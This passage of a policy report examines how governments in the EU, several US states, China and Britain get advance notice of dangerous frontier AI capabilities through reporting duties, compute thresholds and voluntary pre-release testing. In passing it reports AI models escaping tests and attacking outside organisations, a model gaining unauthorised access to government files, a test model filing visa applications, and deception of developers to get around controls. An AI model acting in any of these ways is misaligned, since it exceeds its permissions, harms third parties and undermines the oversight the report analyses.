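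In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

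It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

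On that reading, the Act becomes relevant to an unreleased model only after the model has affected outsiders. Bloomberg's sources suggested a broader theory, that the incidents may reveal a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If the Commission adopted this theory and the courts accepted it, developers would have a strong reason to assess an unreleased model's risks while they could still act on the results. Whether the theory prevails may therefore matter more for advance warning than the size of any fine.

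The AI Office also needs enough people to read what it receives. American intelligence agencies had too few people to do this before India's 1998 nuclear tests. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### California, New York and Illinois

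California passed the first of the three state laws. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York adopted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and then rewrote much of it to match California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July. That law also takes effect in January 2027, but its requirements for safety frameworks and audits start a year later.

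All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do about it. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Each developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and can be fined for breaking the rules in its framework, even if those rules are lenient.

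#### The report at release

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. New York and Illinois copied the "before, or concurrently with" wording. A developer can therefore publish the report and release the model at the same time, without giving the government any advance notice.

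The law's definition of "deploy" may give officials some earlier notice. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A bank that receives a model to find flaws in its own software is presumably using it. If so, a developer that starts with selected partners must publish its report when they get access, and officials can read it weeks or months before the general release. But a developer could describe the same arrangement as an evaluation, and the law does not explain how to distinguish use from evaluation.

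Developers can also remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A detailed account of how a model breaks into power stations, for example, probably shouldn't be public, but governments need that information. Developers must keep the full text for five years, but neither California nor New York requires them to send it to the state. Signatories to the EU's code, however, normally have to give the AI Office an unredacted report.

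#### Summaries of internal risk

Under SB 53, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This is the part of the law most likely to give advance warning, since developers often use a model internally before they sell it and the summary could arrive before release.

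How much notice this gives depends on the calendar. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for $W$ months before release, assesses its risks immediately, and sends a summary every $R$ months. If $W$ is no longer than $R$ and the release could fall anywhere in the reporting cycle, then

$$\text{chance of a summary before release} = \frac{W}{R}, \qquad \text{average notice} = \frac{W^2}{2R}.$$

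With quarterly summaries, the results are as follows. The average counts a release without any notice as zero.

| Internal use before release | Chance of a summary before release | Average notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 33% | 5 days |
| 2 months | 67% | 20 days |
| 3 months | 100% | 45 days |

So the government gets the least notice from the companies that release their models fastest. A fixed deadline, such as ten days after a new model enters internal use, would avoid this problem.

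In California, the developer may choose a different schedule if the schedule is reasonable and the developer informs the office in writing. New York's law, in the text introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), requires the state to agree to any such schedule, and Illinois has a similar condition. Officials in New York and Illinois could therefore refuse a yearly summary, whereas California's would have to argue that the developer's choice was unreasonable.

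The summaries may also be less informative than governments hope. They cover the risk from internal use, such as a hacking model escaping or attacking someone during an experiment. A company could reasonably leave out the separate risk that criminals will misuse the same model after release. A summary might therefore conclude, correctly, that a model is safe for the developer's staff to use, without mentioning that it will soon be dangerous when others can use it.

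A disclosure may also stay with an office that can't assess it. California's Office of Emergency Services deals with wildfires and earthquakes, and would probably need federal help to judge a model's hacking ability. SB 53 allows the office to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries of internal risk, and another clause restricts access to staff with a specific need to know. New York's law expressly lets officials share the summaries with other government bodies, so its officials, unlike California's, have clear permission to send them to CAISI.

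#### Reports after an incident

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three states, the limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Incident reports under SB 53 are unlikely to help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", although the preamble says they will, because most of the incidents the law defines involve harm that has already happened. These are theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The only kind of incident that can happen before anyone is hurt is one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Even then, the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe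 and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

If a developer's test shows that a model can shut down an electricity grid, the developer has no incident to report in any of the three states, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone.

#### Before training

New York and Illinois have a rule that applies before training. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in either state. The statement lists only the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people, so officials know whom to call in an emergency but do not get the kind of advance notice that Executive Order 14110 required. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

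New York could require more disclosure without passing another law, because the RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. A rule requiring developers to report a worrying test result within a few days might fall within that power, though a developer could challenge it in court as going beyond what the legislature intended.

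#### Auditors and fines

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. New York's original bill included a third-party review of safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final law dropped it. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, starting only in 2030 so that the auditing industry had time to grow.

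Under the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. Because audits are annual and check compliance, they will rarely give the first warning about a particular model. But they could make the developer's other reports more trustworthy, since an auditor, like METR in its review of Anthropic, can see what the public version leaves out.

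The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. All three states limit these fines to large developers. A start-up with revenue below $500 million that trains a frontier model must still report incidents and publish a basic report, but the penalty clauses do not cover it. This protects small companies from legal costs they cannot afford, but it also exempts from these fines a new company that has raised billions from investors before earning anything.

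### China

China is the only one of these jurisdictions where regulators examine a model before the public can use it. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the filing works as a licence, because the company waits for approval before launching. It submits its documents and test results to the provincial office, which forwards them to the national one. The process often takes months.

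This gives the Chinese government advance warning of public launches and the power to prevent them. But the assessment mainly covers what a chatbot might say, so a model could pass even if it were extremely good at breaking into networks. Technical requirements from February 2024 list 31 risks, most of them forms of illegal, discriminatory or politically unacceptable content. Companies are also supposed to check whether the model refuses questions it should not answer.

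The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Like the EU's research exemption, this leaves the period when a new capability first appears outside the rules. The Chinese system does not require the regulator to notify other governments.

### When the notice arrives

| | Before or during training | During internal use | By release | After harm |
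|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (revoked) | Training plans and security measures | Safety test results | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| EU | Notice that the model will pass the threshold | Risk assessment, but no fixed report | Model report; full version may be up to 15 working days late | First report in 2 to 15 days |
| California | Nothing | Risk summary, usually every three months | Transparency report, possibly the same day | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
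| New York and Illinois | Owners and contact details | Risk summary; the state must agree to any other schedule | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| China | Nothing | Nothing | Assessment and filing before public launch | Report of illegal content |

After the table's first row, no entry includes a prompt report of a dangerous capability that a developer has found in its own tests, which would be the most useful disclosure. Mehta proposes a system built around such reports. Developers and outside testers would send findings about models in internal use to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to specialist groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have agreed in advance what to do, so it could decide faster.

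Mehta would start with a voluntary pilot and expects it to become law later. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a finding. If the law requires a report whenever a model does well on any hacking test, officials will receive far more reports than they can read. If developers decide what is serious, the companies with the weakest tests will have the least to report. A law could reduce the second problem by specifying the tests, but the tests of 2026 became too easy within months, and legislatures usually take much longer to amend a statute.

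### Why the trigger is computing power

A legal duty needs a trigger that a company can recognise, preferably before the danger exists. The computing power used in training is the usual choice because a company knows roughly how much it will need before it starts. For a standard language model with $N$ parameters that learns from $D$ tokens, the number of operations is approximately

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

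Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about $9.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is well above the European threshold and just below the American one. A slightly longer training run would make the model subject to all three state laws.

Scaling laws show that computing power is also related to ability. Large amounts of it are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and most small firms. Outsiders can roughly check a company's figure against its chips and electricity use. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for using such a threshold as a first step to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and for basing decisions about safety measures on tests. The duties to notify and report are close to what they recommend.

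Sara Hooker is more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon pick out the wrong models. DeepSeek's V3, the basis of its R1 model, supports this view. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the same formula comes to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

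Training methods also keep improving. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues, a model that needs $C_0$ operations today can be matched after $t$ months with

$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/8}.$$

The computation needed to train a model with a given capability falls to a tenth in about 27 months. A capability that required $10^{26}$ operations when California adopted SB 53 in September 2025 would need $10^{25}$ by the end of 2027, far too little to trigger the law. The computation needed could plausibly halve in as little as 5 months or as long as 14, so the tenfold fall could take from about a year and a half to almost four years.

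The threshold will still cover the first model to reach a new capability, as long as the leading companies keep spending more. The models it misses will mostly be later, cheaper copies. That gap is tolerable if a government wants to know when a capability first appears, but serious if it wants to know how many companies have it.

SB 53 counts computation from the original training run and later modifications, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but does not mention computation at the time of use. That computation also matters, because UK AISI's experiments with higher token limits showed that a model can often do more if its user lets it work for longer. If a customer spends forty times as much on running a model and it becomes able to complete a dangerous attack, the law requires no new report, because the developer has trained nothing new.

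A developer can also use a large model to write training material for a small one. The state laws do not mention the computation used to produce this material, but the EU's guidelines count much of it.

Legislators foresaw some of these problems. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its abilities, number of users and other criteria, but only if it already knows about the model. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature would still have to pass any changes.

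Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggest replacing the trigger with one that applies to companies instead of individual models, for example those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research. Cheaper training would not weaken such a rule, and it would cover everything the company does, including heavy use of old models. It would miss a company that built something dangerous on a small budget. Combining the two triggers would probably give better coverage than either alone, but it would make the law more complicated.

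### Bills before Congress

The state laws cover an area where Congress has not legislated, and it is uncertain how long they will last. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at overriding state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can pass a federal law that takes precedence, and SB 53 would, by its own terms, yield to one.

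Supporters of a single federal law argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in every state. Law firms disagree about how large this problem is. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the three state laws so similar that they have in effect created a national standard, with some differences over audits, whistleblowers and the agency in charge. The text of the laws supports Davis Wright Tremaine's description more closely on reporting duties. All three also let developers comply by following an equivalent federal standard if the state approves it, so Congress could simplify compliance without abolishing the states' rules.

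The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further than state laws. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Before releasing such a model, developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over information on request, including the model's code and parameters. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The sponsors want Congress to rely on evidence from government tests instead of companies' assurances.

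A law that required officials to test models before release would give real advance warning. Opponents reply that it would amount to a licensing system, delay American companies while foreign rivals carried on, and gather the most valuable models in one place where spies could steal them. The theft problem is serious, though testers could reduce it by working on the developer's own computers. The law's definition of a release would also matter, since a company could still use an untested model internally for months.

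Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

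Going through a court would protect companies from officials who wanted to punish a critic or favour a competitor, and a judge could demand to see the evidence. But a legal standard like "imminent" danger makes it hard to act on an early warning. The earlier officials learn of a danger, the less imminent it is and the weaker their proof will be, particularly for loss of control, where tests are weakest. By the time the government had enough evidence to win its case, it might have too little time left to make use of the warning.

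Bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, the lawmakers chiefly responsible for the three state laws called on the leading companies, without waiting for Congress, to agree among themselves on a pace of development that outsiders could verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that they did not see this as a substitute for legislation, but expected AI to advance faster than governments were acting.

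## What does voluntary early access give governments?

No American or British law requires developers to submit unreleased models for testing, but the leading developers often do so voluntarily. Officials can then test a model before release instead of relying on the company's summary of its risks. This can give a government several weeks' warning, mostly about a model's hacking abilities. But a company can withdraw its consent, and Britain learned in September 2026 that its access also depended on the United States.

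### The testing agreements

Britain set up UK AISI in 2023, and the institute has always depended on developers' cooperation. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* reported in February 2025 that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, intended to make the voluntary agreements mandatory. The institute's testing was still voluntary in September 2026, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

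CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. The total may include tests of models that had already been released, so it doesn't show how often officials had advance warning.

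Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with few or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, and the agreements allow it to be done on classified systems. A company would struggle to do the same testing itself, because most of its staff don't know which details of a weapon are secret. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said CAISI offered national security expertise beyond the company's own (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

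In the same article, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that CAISI had fewer technical staff and less computing power than the big technology companies. Too little computing power can make a test understate a model's abilities. UK AISI is the best-funded body of its kind, but Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, wrote that several of its staff had reportedly been off work with stress.

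### Executive Order 14409

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability prompted the White House to seek a more regular procedure. An early draft of the resulting order would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By 21 May 2026, when President Trump was due to sign it, the draft made review voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry wanted 14 days. According to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had objected. On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day period.

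*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) covers unreleased models in Section 3. Under clause (a), agencies must create a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

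The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered, even if it could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus or was unusually good at escaping human control. CAISI could still test such models under its own agreements.

Sacks wrote that the procedure was meant only for models that represent a step change in hacking ability, not for new versions of existing ones, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The order itself does not make this distinction, and making it would be risky, because a newer version of Mythos Preview was clearly better at hacking than the one UK AISI had tested weeks earlier.

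Clause (b) describes what developers may volunteer to do:

- They can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. This could give officials their earliest notice, because a developer can ask long before the model is finished.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- They can work with the government to choose those partners.

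The early access period is at most 30 days, so a company that offered three days would still meet the terms. The period ends when the first partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. If partners have the model for a few weeks before public release, officials have those weeks as well.

Clause (c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Officials who find something alarming can try to persuade the company to wait, but the order gives them no power to require a delay.

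Section 2 covers how to use the warning. It directs the Treasury and the security agencies to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. The administration set up the clearinghouse in July, and Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported that it included developers of open-source models.

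### What 30 days is long enough for

Thirty days is enough for most hacking tests, which take hours or days, but not for an eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's. Thirty days is also enough for officials to make some decisions, such as asking for stronger safeguards, choosing which banks and hospitals should get the model first, or ordering federal agencies to fix a particular flaw.

Voluntary early access gives governments much too little time for large repairs. In the earlier example of the water utilities, the government needs 210 days to decide on the work and carry it out. Suppose equally capable models become widely available 120 days after the first one's release, and officials recognise the danger on their first day of access.

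| Access before release | Lead time | Repairs finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 90 days late |
| 14 days, as some companies wanted | 134 days | 76 days late |
| 30 days, as in the signed order | 150 days | 60 days late |
| 90 days, as in the May draft | 210 days | The day the other models arrive |

In this invented case, cutting the period from 90 days to 30 gives the government two fewer months to make repairs. But a longer period might have discouraged companies from taking part at all. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because developers could fit a 30-day review around their other preparations without delaying a launch. That is a reasonable argument, but officials could also get more notice by testing an unfinished version of the model. They could then have 90 days with it, and the company could still launch on time.

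The model can also help shorten the response time, because defenders can use it to find flaws. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October that officials had found over 1,000 possible security flaws in two trials of frontier models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Someone then has to fix them, and Narayan said officials were working to do that faster. Tonya Ugoretz, a former FBI cybersecurity executive, similarly said the American clearinghouse could send organisations more technical findings than they have the staff to handle.

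Keeping a warning secret also conflicts with using it. Doc McConnell, formerly of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, complained that classified tests and nondisclosure rules would keep new models from people who could be defending networks with them now. But each additional organisation with access is another place from which the model, or a list of unrepaired flaws, could leak.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

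The first big case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, came before the procedure existed. OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for about a month when it announced it on 26 June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company knew it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners.

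The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The administration reportedly hoped intelligence agencies could use the time to identify threats before hostile groups got the model (Kundu, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*).

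Nobody outside the government knew how it chose the customers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* reported that OpenAI executives said they sent officials a list and received feedback. The Telegraph India's *Sol searching* reported that OpenAI's own tests had not put the model in its top category of hacking risk. So the officials either used a stricter standard or did not want to rely on the company's. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* objected that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend networks.

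CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The government had therefore known about the model for about a month before the first partners could use it, and roughly six weeks before the public could.

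OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that testers had found problems and the company had made "many changes", according to Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*. If so, the review made the product safer before launch as well as informing officials. But Altman did not describe the changes, and he has good reason to praise the officials because he needs them to clear the next model.

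The process may also not have been fully voluntary. Earlier in June, the government had forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026), Ji described the arrangement as soft compliance, in which a company can't really refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

### A confidential framework

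The administration finished the framework for voluntary reviews by its deadline of 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details until officials briefed them on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. At that meeting, advisers reportedly told the companies that they would not test open-weight models for now. The national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce led the work jointly.

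The White House did not publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release a review's results or say whether they had taken part.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the liberal Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, wrote to Trump asking him to make the framework public. In the letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they argued that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see it to write good laws. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security.

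Semafor's Reed Albergotti found the secrecy less alarming. He argued that no test can yet certify a model as safe, so the main purpose of the reviews is to give the government a head start. That head start may be useful for attack and defence, and officials would want to keep it private anyway.

Secrecy makes most sense for the tests. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, developers could train models to do well or badly on them. Officials have less obvious reason to hide how long a review lasts, which agency runs it or what happens after a bad result. A small company that has never met these officials needs this information to decide whether to submit a model. Outsiders also need it to judge whether the system gives any warning.

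The public learns little from voluntary reviews, as OpenAI's Astra shows. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking. Altman told Axios that the company had submitted the model for government review though it did not have to, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. He called the review productive. If officials found something serious, nothing obliged them to tell Congress, the states or the hospitals that might need to prepare.

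### America goes first

UK AISI also tested Astra before its release, but it did not get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before that model came out on 1 September. ITPro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had tested them. Koopman quotes a senior American official as saying this was "because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, and that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with allies. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg,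 according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In public, the British government said only that the institute was still working closely with the United States and the companies, and that no country could tackle these risks alone.

The request resembles the order, which gives the federal government access before "other trusted partners", a phrase that could include an allied government. If Britain had to wait until the first partners got a model, it might have very little time before public release. With GPT-5.6, it would have had 13 days, compared with about six weeks for the United States. This could also hurt the United States, because British testers sometimes find things that others have missed.

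On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that Britain would again be able to test leading models before release. Asked by a reporter whether this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute did test Mythos 5.2 before its release.

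Britain has a well-funded institute, a close alliance with the United States and a minister who could lobby the White House. A government without a testing agreement (the first row of the table above) usually has to wait for a public release or hope that an ally will pass on a warning. It still benefits when American companies fix widely used software, since the same update protects a ministry in Nairobi. But early access is unlikely to help with programs that only the ministry uses, because nobody else has a reason to check them.

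A model can also affect such a government before its release. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, reportedly during testing.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, between the request to withhold models from Britain and its reversal, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking during training and deployment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, and bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to check it too. A board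 committee at each company will receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

None of these commitments requires a company to notify the government. If an auditor finds that a company missed a dangerous capability, the auditor tells the board, and officials find out only if the company decides to tell them or another rule requires it. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

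The accord could still improve advance warning indirectly, because a company that monitors its models during training will know about a danger sooner and have more to tell officials if they ask. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the companies and the administration's AI task force set on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for the controls in place, and its board committee will "aim" to have met. The government has set no date for receiving anything from the companies.

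At the same meeting, officials repeated their assessment that recent cryptographic discoveries by AI companies posed no immediate and widespread threat. The government had therefore learned enough to assess the danger, even though the accord did not require anyone to report it.

The task force has gone further on incidents, telling companies in October that reporting security incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. It did not explain how it would enforce this or what the penalty would be. The duty also begins only after an incident has happened. Anthropic, for example, told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website, one in May and 19 in August.

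### Should early access be compulsory?

Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up and change. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 within weeks of the June order, before the framework was ready. The European Commission, by contrast, could not enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models until a year after they took effect. An agency can also rewrite a hacking test as soon as it becomes too easy for new models, without a legislature's approval.

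Supporters also expect companies to be more candid with a partner than with a regulator. The GPT-5.6 review offers some support for this. OpenAI's engineers argued with the testers about which behaviour was a fault, whereas a company facing a fine might have sent lawyers and the minimum paperwork. But the government had just shown, with Anthropic, that it could take a model off the market. OpenAI may have been open because it feared similar action, in which case the review is poor evidence of what goodwill alone can achieve.

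Companies may also stop cooperating when early access matters most. A company with a bad test result and a rival about to launch has the strongest reason to skip a review, and the order lets it do so. A change of government can weaken a promise too. In 2023, President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from many of the same companies on security testing, information sharing and other matters. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 of the companies whether they would keep their commitments. *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

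A binding law could restrain the government as well. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that officials should not use the order to punish companies for political reasons. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had the same worry about letting officials help choose a model's first users. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would make such pressure harder to apply, and companies might feel safer sharing bad news.

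The main objection to a binding law is that compulsory testing could turn into a licence to publish software. But a law could require companies to provide models for testing without making them get permission for release. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published a paper calling for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Two days later, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman was urging lawmakers to reject pre-release approvals. These positions are compatible, though both suit a large company that can easily afford the tests.

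If the only goal is advance warning, compulsory access would be enough. A short law could guarantee CAISI a minimum period with each new frontier model, cover biology and loss of control as well as hacking, and let the agency choose the tests. The law would also need to fund more staff and computing power, or the guaranteed period would run out while models waited to be tested.

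## What did governments know before Claude Mythos and Fable 5 were released?

The US government knew about Claude Mythos Preview at least nine days before its limited release on 7 April 2026. Fable 5, Anthropic's first model of this class for the general public, followed on 9 June. Anthropic says officials knew the release date in advance and did not object. Three days after the launch, they forced Anthropic to withdraw the model because Amazon had reported a way to bypass its safeguards.

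### From internal use to the limited release

Anthropic saw signs during training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use the model widely, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's computer systems, its first such check (*System Card*, 2026). Internal use began on 24 February. Testing then revealed the hacking abilities that led the company to hold the model back.

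Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations. The system card does not name them or give dates for the testing, so some government specialists may have known about the model well before anyone told the White House.

On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left descriptions of the model in a data store that anyone could search. The company confirmed that it was testing the model with early-access customers. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a draft blog post in the data store predicted a wave of models that could exploit flaws far faster than defenders could cope with. The leak gave any government that followed the news, including hostile ones, a fairly specific warning 12 days before the limited release.

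Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately telling top American officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026.

The date of the first briefing is not public, but it was no later than 29 March, when Axios published its report. An Anthropic official said in *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) that the company had briefed senior officials "prior to any external release" and that its discussions had included CAISI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. If "external release" includes early access for customers, the first briefing took place before 26 March. If it means only the release of 7 April, officials may have read about the model in Fortune first.

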